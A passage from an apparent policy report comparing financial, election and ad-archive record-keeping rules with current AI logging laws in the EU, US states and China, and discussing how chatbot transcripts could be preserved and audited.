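Some critics of the sweep questioned whether firms could have complied at all. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from a 2024 settlement with Qatalyst, which had worked on the problem for at least sixteen years, because they saw no "achievable path to compliance." Critics also complained that people now text as casually as they once chatted in a hallway, and the SEC had never required firms to write down hallway conversations. This is a fair complaint about scope, but it is less persuasive for a text that asks a customer to invest.

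The SEC has not brought a similar set of cases since January 2025. In March 2026, Uyeda told investment advisers that stand-alone cases over unrecorded messages were no longer a priority (Nicodemus, 2026). But firms that had already settled got no relief. Apex Clearing settled in August 2024 and came under stricter and costlier supervision than firms that settled five months later. Apex asked for the milder terms, but the SEC refused by two votes to one. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in August 2026 (*Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026).

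The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that broker-dealers must join, still brings such cases, though the fines are smaller. In January 2026 it fined Benjamin F. Edwards & Co. $750,000 over unrecorded messages. Global Relay, which sells archiving software, reports an $850,000 fine against Ally Invest for record-keeping violations. The rule has not changed, and the lawyer Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, warns broker-dealers against assuming that regulators no longer care.

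Experts interviewed for *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) thought the penalties had made firms work harder at keeping records. That seems likely after $2.3 billion in fines, but it is their opinion. Measuring the effect would require a count of unrecorded business messages before and after the sweep, which regulators do not publish.

### When an AI system writes the message

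As of August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had written a retention rule specifically for AI. Existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). A company that sells compliance technology organized the panel, but FINRA takes the same position in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), which reminded firms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools.

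A customer chatbot is the easier case. Plyler (2025) points out in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's answers can fall into any of the three categories in FINRA's rules: correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications. The category depends on the audience. A message to one customer is correspondence, but one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which a supervisor generally has to approve before use. A chatbot that gives similar answers to hundreds of customers does not fit clearly into either category, but the firm has to keep the answers either way.

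FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) gave generative AI its own section for the first time. It suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). But FINRA presented these as practices to consider, so a firm that doesn't adopt them has not necessarily broken a rule.

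FINRA published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of its member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). In the new report, FINRA warns that agents working with little human checking create risks that "limited auditability" can make worse. It suggests logging activity in detail and keeping agents out of systems that trade, move money or change accounts.

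Firms have more trouble with what employees type into AI tools. Suppose a financial adviser asks a chatbot to write an email that makes an 8% loss in a client's fund sound smaller. The chatbot produces three drafts, and the adviser edits one and sends it. The sent email is clearly a record, but the prompt and the two unused drafts are harder to classify because the firm never sent them to a customer.

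A firm could reasonably compare prompts to rough notes, or to the interim versions of the daily trade list that the audit trail leaves out. But in this example only the prompt would prove that the adviser had meant to play down the loss. A rule that covers every prompt would keep that evidence, which a rule limited to finished communications would lose, but it would also collect many routine requests, such as those to fix grammar.

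A firm may have no duty to record a conversation between a broker and a customer. But if an AI tool in the meeting software turns the conversation into a transcript and a summary, the firm has documents about its business that would not otherwise exist. Deleting the transcript may destroy a required record, and would leave nobody able to check whether the summary was accurate.

Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, has acknowledged that AI-generated records have made the confusion over the rule worse. The SEC has withdrawn a 2023 proposal that could have expanded record-keeping for some uses of AI. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, has asked the agency to modernize the existing rules. The SEC's latest rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to broker-dealer record-keeping, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

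### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A fixed retention period that starts when a record is created would work for chatbots too. It could be shorter than three years, since even six months would have covered the bromide patient's three months of exposure. The audit trail would also be fairly easy to adopt, because nobody normally needs to edit a transcript after the conversation ends.

The audit trail in the SEC's rule must let a firm re-create a deleted record until the record's retention period ends. The same requirement would be a problem for chatbots, because a user's delete button would hide a conversation without erasing it. A developer could instead log the time of each deletion and discard the content, but an investigator would then know only that a chat had existed and when it was deleted, not what the chatbot had written.

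Unrecorded messages should be less of a problem with a hosted chatbot than with a human broker, because every answer from ChatGPT passes through OpenAI's servers, while a broker can switch to a private phone. Records can still be missing if a deployer chooses zero data retention, an employee uses a chatbot the firm has not approved, or someone with a good enough computer runs a downloadable model at home. If a retention duty applied only to the large developers, some people with sensitive questions would probably move to systems that keep nothing, much as bankers moved to WhatsApp.

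The system of inspection is much harder to copy. An executive's promise to hand over records is credible because a broker-dealer needs permission to operate. Apex's settlement disqualified it from FINRA membership until FINRA approved its return, a serious threat to a firm that cannot trade without membership. American chatbot developers need no such license, and no inspector routinely examines their transcripts. JPMorgan was licensed and inspected, and its employees still broke the rule for years. A retention duty for chatbots that nobody checked would probably work even less well.

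The records themselves differ even more. In *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), its justification for Rule 17a-4, the SEC argued that any prudent business would keep most of these records anyway. That is true of a list of trades, but a prudent chatbot company might well prefer to erase a conversation about a miscarriage or an affair, because keeping it exposes the user to hackers, lawyers and the company's own staff. Brokers also write business messages as part of their job and know the firm keeps them, whereas people often use a chatbot because they think nobody else will read what they type.

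Keeping only the chatbot's side would not solve this, because the answers often repeat what the user revealed and are hard to judge without the user's questions.

Large collections of AI chats are much easier to store than to protect and search. The publishers suing OpenAI allege that it compressed tens of billions of consumer chats. If an average chat took up 10 kilobytes, 20 billion of them would fill 200 terabytes, which a large cloud company can store cheaply. But while FINRA can ask a firm for one broker's emails about one customer, a regulator looking for bad medical advice would have to search through millions of people's health questions.

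Financial record-keeping rules therefore fit some AI systems much better than others. A bank's customer-service chatbot conducts identifiable business for a company that already keeps records of its dealings with customers. So does an agent that places orders or moves money, and its actions can be logged without recording anyone's private thoughts. For general conversations with a consumer chatbot, the most useful part of the financial rules may be the right of European clients to a copy of their records. With a similar right, a person harmed by an answer could get the conversation without waiting for a regulator or suing first, if the developer still had it.

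## What record-keeping rules in elections have shown

US election officials have to keep the records of a federal election for 22 months, even if nobody disputes the result. They also have to let people check the count without revealing how anyone voted. AI developers would face much the same problem if outsiders could inspect their transcripts, because most users don't want strangers to know what they asked.

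### The 22-month rule

Congress passed the federal rule on keeping election records in the Civil Rights Act of 1960, when officials in parts of the South were stopping Black citizens from registering and federal investigators needed records to prove it. The rule, in the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title, applies to elections for president, vice president or Congress, including primaries. Officials must keep "all records and papers" they receive that relate to registration or any other "act requisite to voting." The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Law Constraints on Post-Election "Audits"* (2021) interprets this to include digital records.

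The duty to preserve election records falls on the official who holds them, unless the state names a custodian to take it over. If officials give ballots to a private company to examine, the Justice Department expects the officials to keep final control over storage and physical access to the ballots. A similar rule would be useful for AI logs, since a developer's logs may be stored in a customer's cloud account and each company could claim the other was responsible for preserving them.

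An official who willfully fails to keep the records faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone else who willfully steals, destroys, hides or alters the records. The statute gives the attorney general, but not voters, the right to inspect and copy the records after sending a written demand that gives a reason.

Congress may have chosen a 22-month retention period because it ends about two months before the next federal general election, which gives counties time to empty their storerooms, but neither the statute nor the department's guidance gives a reason. A fairly short period works for elections partly because losing candidates learn the result within weeks and have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice, however, may not connect it with an illness for years.

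Anyone who needs the records for longer than the retention period must act before it ends. On August 31, 2006, two days before the 22-month period ended, plaintiffs in Ohio sued over the 2004 presidential election. The judge then ordered the county election boards to keep the ballots, although the boards were not parties to the lawsuit, according to *Court Orders Preservation of Ohio's 2004 Presidential Election Ballots* (2006).

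The phrase "act requisite to voting" leaves room for argument about which records count. California law is more specific about electronic data. One section of the California Statutes, *Applicability to the offices of President, Vice President, United States Senator*, lists the types that officials must store unaltered for 22 months. The first type listed is all data from the voting system.

### The Georgia election server

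Until December 2017, a center at Kennesaw State University maintained Georgia's central election server. In August 2016, Logan Lamb, a security expert, found that anyone could download voters' personal details and polling-place supervisors' passwords from the center's website. Lamb told the center's director, but one of Lamb's colleagues could still get in in February 2017. The FBI took the server that March, according to the federal district court in *Curling v. Kemp* (N.D. Ga. 2018).

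On July 3, 2017, a group of voters and election reformers sued to make Georgia retire its voting machines. Four days later, technicians at Kennesaw State University's election center wiped a server that held state election data. The university's second server, which held similar data, was also wiped on August 9, less than a day after the lawsuit moved to federal court. The Associated Press learned of the July erasure only in October, from a state lawyer's email, according to its story carried by MPR News (2017).

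The first server had held data on Georgia's 6.7 million voters and files for setting up elections, according to The EDU Ledger's *Q&A*. It could have helped show whether an intruder had interfered with those files while the server was exposed to the internet.

Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, first blamed the erasure on "undeniable ineptitude." Logikcull's *The Spoliation of an Election* notes that a state report later described the erasure as standard IT practice. WABE's *KSU Says Elections Server Was Wiped After FBI Gave Clearance* reports the university's explanation that the FBI had already copied the server and finished its investigation. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, because wiping the server would do little to hide data the FBI already had. But Georgia's lawyers had to ask the FBI whether it still had the copy, so nobody had confirmed this before the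 server was wiped.

The FBI still had a copy, which the plaintiffs obtained in late December 2019, nearly two and a half years after the erasure. Lamb, by then their expert, found signs of tampering, while state officials said they had seen no evidence that anyone had compromised election data, according to an Associated Press report on Election Law Blog. Lamb also found that the server's access logs went back only to November 10, 2016, two days after the presidential election, so they were already incomplete when the FBI copied them.

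The plaintiffs asked the court to presume that the lost data would have hurt the state's case. Their *Curling Spoliation Brief* (2019) also accused the state of destroying data on memory cards and in the voting machines. In *Curling v. Raffensperger* (2019), the court criticized the state's "inconsistent candor" about the server and wrote that this affected the evidence. The court appears never to have imposed a specific penalty for the erasure. ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block* reports that the lawsuit ended in March 2025, when Judge Amy Totenberg ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so the court could not consider the merits of their claims.

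The technicians wiped the server with 14 months left in the 22-month retention period for the 2016 election. The rule probably covered at least some of the files, and the lawsuit was a second reason to keep them. The evidence survived only because another organization had made a copy.

### The FBI's seizure of Fulton County's ballots

On January 28, 2026, the FBI seized more than 600 boxes of 2020 election records from Fulton County, Georgia. Joe Biden had narrowly won the state, and Donald Trump, president again by 2026, has never accepted the result. The federal retention period had ended in September 2022, and Georgia's 24-month period had ended that November. In June 2024 the court clerk who held the records asked for permission to destroy them, but they were still in a county warehouse when the FBI arrived.

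The government's case rested on an FBI agent's affidavit. It described almost 18,000 missing ballot images (scans of each ballot made by the counting machines), possible duplicate ballots, unsigned machine printouts covering 315,000 ballots, and absentee ballots with no folds. The agent wrote that anyone who had caused these problems on purpose might have broken the 22-month rule or a separate law against counting false ballots.

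The county replied that officials had counted the votes three times, once by hand, and that several investigations had found mistakes but no fraud. It argued that Georgia law did not require officials to keep ballot images in 2020, and that the five-year time limit for charges had passed. It called the criminal investigation a pretext for getting records the Justice Department was already suing for. Government lawyers answered that civil and criminal investigations often take place at the same time, as Brumback reported in *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County*.

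In May, Judge J.P. Boulee of the federal court in Atlanta let the government keep the records. His ruling, *Pitts v. United States of America* (2026), found parts of the affidavit misleading. For example, the affidavit presented an unfinished recount total as if the county had reported it as final. But the county had to show that the government had acted with "callous disregard" for its constitutional rights, and Boulee decided that it had not met this very high standard. The ruling also noted that some conduct might still be recent enough to prosecute.

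One dispute was over whether someone had altered ballot images. A witness told the FBI that some files appeared to have changed as late as January 11, 2024, and that missing hash files were a "red flag." The county's expert, Ryan Macias, testified that state staff might only have renamed the images. If officials had computed a hash of each image in 2020 and stored it separately, anyone could have settled this quickly, because renaming a file does not change the hash of its contents.

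Fulton County complained in its *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) that the FBI had taken the "original—and only—copy" of the records. The government later gave the county digital copies, some of which the county found unreadable. The copies weakened the county's argument that it needed the originals back, but they are less useful as a check on the FBI because the FBI made them after the seizure.

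By late November the investigation had produced no charges. On November 24 a state judge ordered Fulton County to give unredacted copies of its 2020 records to Georgia's State Election Board, whose Republican majority had long wanted to examine them. The judge also restricted who could see the copies. *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reports that the county appealed the same day because it feared the records could reveal how people had voted. Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026) reports that a judge stopped the handover hours before the deadline.

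The surviving ballots could help the county defend its count, and destroying them in 2024 would surely have fed suspicions of a cover-up. But voters had no say in what the government did with their ballots more than five years later. Stored chats would carry the same risk, since a future government might want them for a purpose that neither the developer nor its users intended.

### Keeping ballots secret while checking the count

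Officials must not be able to link a ballot to the person who cast it. Otherwise an employer could demand proof of how an employee had voted. Ballots therefore have no names on them, and election offices keep them separate from the list of people who voted. If 812 people signed in at a polling place and the box contains 815 ballots, officials can tell that something is wrong without knowing how anybody voted.

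This separation can fail. Georgia's old touchscreen machines stored votes in the order people cast them and gave each one a serial number and a time. Someone who saw a neighbor vote at 9:14 could look for the vote recorded at that time. Groves also reports that a Princeton researcher used AI in 2026 to exploit a weakness in Georgia's current system, and said this could reveal with high confidence how some people voted. An AI company that removed names from transcripts but left the exact times would create a similar risk.

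Unlinked records would be enough to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they would not help someone suing over one of those answers, who has to prove which conversation was theirs.

The old machines had a worse problem, because they kept no paper record of each vote, and a log offers little protection if the system under suspicion can rewrite it. In a courtroom demonstration in 2018, the computer scientist Alex Halderman used an infected memory card to switch votes between candidates on the same type of machine. The malicious software also changed the machine's logs and counters, so the totals matched and the fraud was undetectable.

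### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit uses paper ballots to check whether machines picked the right winner. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the method. In the version that compares individual ballots, it works as follows:

1. Officials confirm that they have stored the ballots securely and that the number of ballots agrees with the number of people who voted.
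2. They fix a list of every box and how many ballots it holds, along with a file of how the machine read each ballot.
3. They set a risk limit, such as 5%. This is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.
4. At a public meeting, people roll ten-sided dice to produce a long random number, called a seed. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, such as the 37th ballot in box 12. Anyone can run the program and get the same list.
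5. Auditors find those ballots, read them by eye and compare them with the machine's file.
6. If the sample supports the result strongly enough, the audit ends. If it doesn't, the auditors check more ballots, and may have to count them all by hand.

Suppose the machines counted 10,000 ballots and reported 5,100 votes for Ms. Adams and 4,900 for Mr. Brown. If Adams did not win, the machines must have misread at least 100 ballots, or 1% of the total, because moving 100 votes from her to Brown would produce a tie. In that case, the chance that a randomly chosen ballot was read correctly is at most 99%, and the chance of checking 299 ballots and finding no error is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If all 299 match the machines' readings, the audit can stop.

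Audits of close elections need larger samples. If Adams had won by 20 votes, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 ballots. Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted every ballot by hand. During that audit, a monitor found unattended ballots and unsealed bags in Fulton County. Statistical methods can't make up for the possibility that someone swapped ballots before an audit.

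The order of the steps is essential, and would be just as important for AI transcripts. Suppose a company holds 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain dangerous advice, and an auditor will read 150 chosen at random. If the company has to lock the whole set before the sample is chosen, the chance that the sample misses all 20 is only about 4%. If it can still edit the transcripts when it learns which 150 the auditor will read, it can rewrite the dangerous ones, about three on average, and the auditor will find no dangerous advice. The company could lock the set by giving a copy to someone else or by publishing a cryptographic commitment.

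The company could still leave out the 20 transcripts before it fixed the set. Election officials can detect missing ballots by comparing the ballots with the list of voters, so an AI auditor would need an independent count of conversations, perhaps from billing records. Even that count would not catch every substitution. Georgia's election director told the FBI that if the totals still matched, officials could not detect fake ballots swapped for real ones during one stage of processing.

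Auditors also need a rule for records they can't find. In a risk-limiting audit, they treat a missing ballot as evidence against the reported winner, so losing ballots can't make the result look safer. AI auditors could likewise count missing transcripts against the company. OpenAI replaced roughly 9% of the conversations in the sample it gave to the publishers suing it. If the auditor had to assume that every missing conversation contained copied text, OpenAI would have a strong reason not to lose any.

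### Archives of political advertising

Facebook and Google built public archives of political ads after the 2016 US election, partly so outsiders could see who was paying to influence voters. Since the companies also sell and display the ads, they control both the evidence and access to it.

On December 10, 2019, two days before the UK general election, about 74,000 political ads disappeared from Facebook's ad library, roughly 40% of its British political ads. Facebook blamed a technical fault. There is no good evidence that it removed the ads deliberately, but voters and reporters lost access to them just when they were most useful. Outsiders could measure the loss because they had earlier figures to compare with.

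Facebook's parent company, Meta, also deletes ads from its ad library after seven years. According to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library*, deletions were due to begin with the oldest American ads in 2025, followed by British ads starting in late November of that year and EU ads starting in April 2026. On this schedule, the ads from Britain's December 2019 campaign will disappear in December 2026. Seven years is much longer than the 30 days that developers typically keep a deleted chat, but too short for a historian who wants to compare elections over several decades.

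Google's archive lost European ads much more suddenly. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) announced that Google would stop running political ads in the EU before new rules took effect there in October 2025. Google considered the legal definition of a political ad too broad to apply reliably. Its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* promised that past election ads would "remain publicly accessible," though "subject to retention policies."

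On September 28, 2025, Liz Carolan, who writes a newsletter on Irish politics and technology, noticed that the political ads were gone from Google's public archive. Seven years of data from 27 countries had become inaccessible, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. A researcher writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, called this a deletion. Google may still hold the data internally, but that doesn't help people who relied on the archive.

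The new EU Regulation 2024/900 requires publishers to keep information about a political ad for seven years after they last show it. Most of the lost archive predates the regulation, so the regulation offered it little protection. There is also much less to preserve now that Google and Meta have stopped accepting political ads in the EU. Some advertisers will probably get around the bans, and the platforms may not recognize or label those ads as political.

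An AI developer that voluntarily published a sample of its transcripts could later withdraw it. For such an archive to be reliable, the developer would have to deposit copies with a library or regulator that it can't order to delete them. The EU regulation takes a step in this direction by providing for a central European repository of online political ads, but it still relies on the platforms to supply the entries.

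## What AI laws require developers and deployers to log

The European Union, China and several US states have laws that require AI companies to keep records. Most of these records cover a company's safety policies, how it tests its systems and what it does after an accident. Few of the laws require a company to keep what a system wrote to a particular person, so a developer could obey nearly all of them and still have no copy of a disputed chat.

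### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples.

Under the act, the developer is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. If a software firm builds a CV sorter on one of OpenAI's models, the software firm has the developer's duties for the sorter, and an employer that uses it is the deployer.

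| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls | At least 6 months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least 6 months |
| 18 | Developer | Keep technical and quality-control documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
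| 73 | Developer, sometimes deployer | Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 10 or 2 in some cases |

None of the duties to log or keep documents applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

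One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

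Some systems may never have to keep logs. If a system is already on the market when the logging duties start, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and stayed much the same could therefore remain exempt, unless its developer intended it for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. AI products rarely stay the same for long, so this exemption may be narrow, but it gives companies a reason to call their changes minor.

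### What an event log can leave out

Article 12 requires "automatic recording of events" relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or major changes to the system, helping the developer monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance, for instance by their faces. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Even these logs need not include the image of a face that the system failed to recognize.

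For everything else, the act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute notes in its advice to engineers.

Suppose a CV-screening tool rejects Ms. Novak. Its log might contain the time, her application number, the model version, a score of 38 out of 100 and the word "rejected." A regulator could use this to confirm the rejection and compare her score with other applicants' scores. But if the model had also written that her two years at home with a child made her unreliable, the log could lawfully omit that sentence, even though it would be the best evidence of discrimination.

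A regulator might argue that a log without the text can't serve the first purpose in Article 12, because discrimination is one of the risks the act is meant to address. This reading is reasonable for a system whose main output is text. A detailed logging standard could settle the question, but until one exists, developers will decide for themselves what to log, and they can save money by logging less.

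The six-month rule has gaps. Developers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control," according to both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. The duty to keep the CV sorter's logs therefore falls on the software firm if the tool runs on the firm's servers, or on the employer if it runs on the employer's machines. A third company, such as the one that serves the underlying model, may hold the fullest transcript and have no duty under either article. Other laws, above all data protection law, also take precedence over both articles and could require earlier deletion.

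Six months may also be too short for a job applicant, who needs time to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer.

The ten-year duty covers documentation rather than logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the papers from any outside body that assessed the system, and the developer's declaration that it complies. In 2037 an investigator could still read how accurate the CV sorter was in testing in 2027, but the log of Ms. Novak's rejection might have been deleted nine and a half years earlier.

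Ms. Novak would also have trouble getting the log while it existed. The deployer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make the decision, and Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation in some cases. Neither entitles her to the log, which the act makes available to authorities.

### Whether a general chatbot is high-risk

The act's list of high-risk uses does not include general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Grok, so most people have assumed that only the lighter rules apply to them, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The list covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but not advice about table salt. A chatbot becomes a medical device only if its developer intends it for medical purposes.

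The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could change this. Under the draft, a system that its developer presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed a manager using the system to rank job applicants.

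Developers will probably write clearer exclusions, since that is far cheaper than complying. The guidelines are still a draft, published in May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts. For now, it is safest to assume that the logging rules usually do not cover a general chatbot, but could apply to a developer that markets one carelessly.

A deployer can move a chatbot into the high-risk class without the developer's involvement. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the developer's duties. The original developer must then supply technical information and access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The employer would have to provide the authorities with six months of logs, but OpenAI or Google might keep the conversations themselves on their servers for only 30 days.

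### Incident reports and the ban on altering the system

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents caused by their high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The developer normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

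These deadlines don't limit how long a company takes to detect an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false Philadelphia tip, then another nine or ten days to tell the police. A deadline like Article 73's would apply only to the second period.

After reporting an incident, the developer must investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause "prior to informing the competent authorities," according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. This is the closest the act comes to protecting evidence of an accident. Suppose a hospital's triage system sends a heart patient to the back of the queue. The developer's engineers might want to retrain it at once, which would help the next patient but make the old behavior harder to reproduce.

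The ban is fairly weak. The company has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The wording covers investigations that involve altering the system, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover routine updates. The ban also doesn't mention the logs, which could expire in the meantime.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has been in force since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't take effect until December 2027, so developers probably have little to report under Article 73 before then.

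Since August 2025, Article 55 of the act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on Article 73 does not cover these reports. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years.

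That is a long time, but the company has to learn about the incident first. If a user dies and the family doesn't connect the death with a chatbot until months later, there may be no evidence left to gather.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. An open letter in the same issue complains that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The complaint is fair, because a company's incident count depends on how well it searches its own transcripts, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

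### The AI Office's power to stop deletion

The July 2026 amendments also added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office require a company to retain "all data and documents" the office considers necessary for checking compliance with the act. For chatbots, this power may prove more useful than the logging articles. The office can also inspect business premises, copy records and question staff.

The power applies to AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with a few exceptions, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit the first description. Grok fits both, since the same company built it and put it on X. A system does not have to be high-risk for the power to apply.

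The office can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, before it opens a formal investigation. A company that disobeys can be fined.

This resembles the Commission's January 2026 order to X, but it also covers chatbots outside social networks. Like that order, it can save only what a company still holds, and it can be used only to check compliance with the AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent if the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The office could therefore order a company to keep relevant prompts and images. Bad advice about salt breaks no obvious rule in the act, so the office might have no grounds for an order.

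### US state laws

The best-known state laws on advanced AI deal with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

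Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A chatbot that answers a question badly is not obviously out of control, so the bromide case and Grok's posts probably would not have qualified.

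Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a document it must publish has to keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator could use this rule to recover a redacted paragraph from a safety framework, but not a deleted chat.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as they offered a model plus five years. Amendments then rewrote the act to largely follow California's law. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, but they would examine transcripts only if the framework depended on them.

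A lawsuit over negligence would usually need both test records and output records. If a developer's tests show that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 2 of 1,000 trials, a court learns that such advice was possible and that the developer knew, but not whether the chatbot gave it to the plaintiff. A transcript of one bad answer proves what the plaintiff read, but it is little evidence of how common such answers were or whether anyone at the company had been warned.

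California's employment rules come much closer to preserving outputs. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the inputs to a decision and its results. If Ms. Novak had applied for a job in Los Angeles, the employer would have had to keep her score and, very likely, the model's remark about her two years at home. She could then have sought those records through a discrimination complaint or a lawsuit.

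California's four-year retention period is eight times the European minimum. The California rule also defines the records to keep by their role in a decision, while the European rule refers to "events." California's approach works for hiring because each decision has a clear subject, date and employer. A similar rule would be harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 that would have required deployers to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after they last used a system. Lawmakers postponed it and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law also sets a three-year retention period, for records that show compliance. Such records could show, for example, that a landlord told an applicant about its screening software, but they would not necessarily contain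 everything the software produced.

California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, may be the US law most relevant to the private chats in the wrongful-death lawsuits. From July 2027, chatbot operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The reports cannot identify anyone. The state might infer from a sudden fall in referrals that something was wrong with a chatbot, but parents would learn nothing from the reports about their own child's conversations.

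### China's six-month logs

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that run networks to log network operations and security events, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Rules on synthetic media that took effect in 2023 also require providers to review what users enter and what the system produces, and to keep the related logs. These rules apply to ordinary chatbots because they aren't limited to systems classed as high-risk.

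These rules still don't clearly require a full transcript. A "network log" could contain an account, an address and a time but not the system's answer. Providers do have to keep records when they find illegal content, so illegal outputs are probably better preserved than legal outputs that harm a user.

Labeling rules that took effect in September 2025 also require providers to put visible labels on many kinds of AI output and hidden labels in the files. The hidden labels give the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's duty to label it, but must log who received it and keep the record for at least six months.

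Hidden labels could help distinguish AI outputs from human ones, a problem in the Zurich experiment on Reddit that an archive alone can't solve. A file labeled with a provider's code and a reference number can be traced even after the original post is gone, as long as the label is intact. Labels are often easy to strip out, and they are much harder to keep attached to plain text that someone has copied and pasted. The EU's rule on machine-readable marking began applying to older systems on December 2, 2026, but it does not require logging who received what.

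China's rules are a model for preserving evidence, but they also make surveillance easier. Users generally have to register with a real phone number, and the state can demand the logs. A record that could help someone harmed by a chatbot can therefore also help the police find someone who asked it about a banned subject.

### Officials' chats as public records

Public-records law applies based on who used the chatbot, not who built it. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. His department had refused an earlier request for the entire history because it mixed official and personal use. The department released the chats after the magazine limited its request to official ones.

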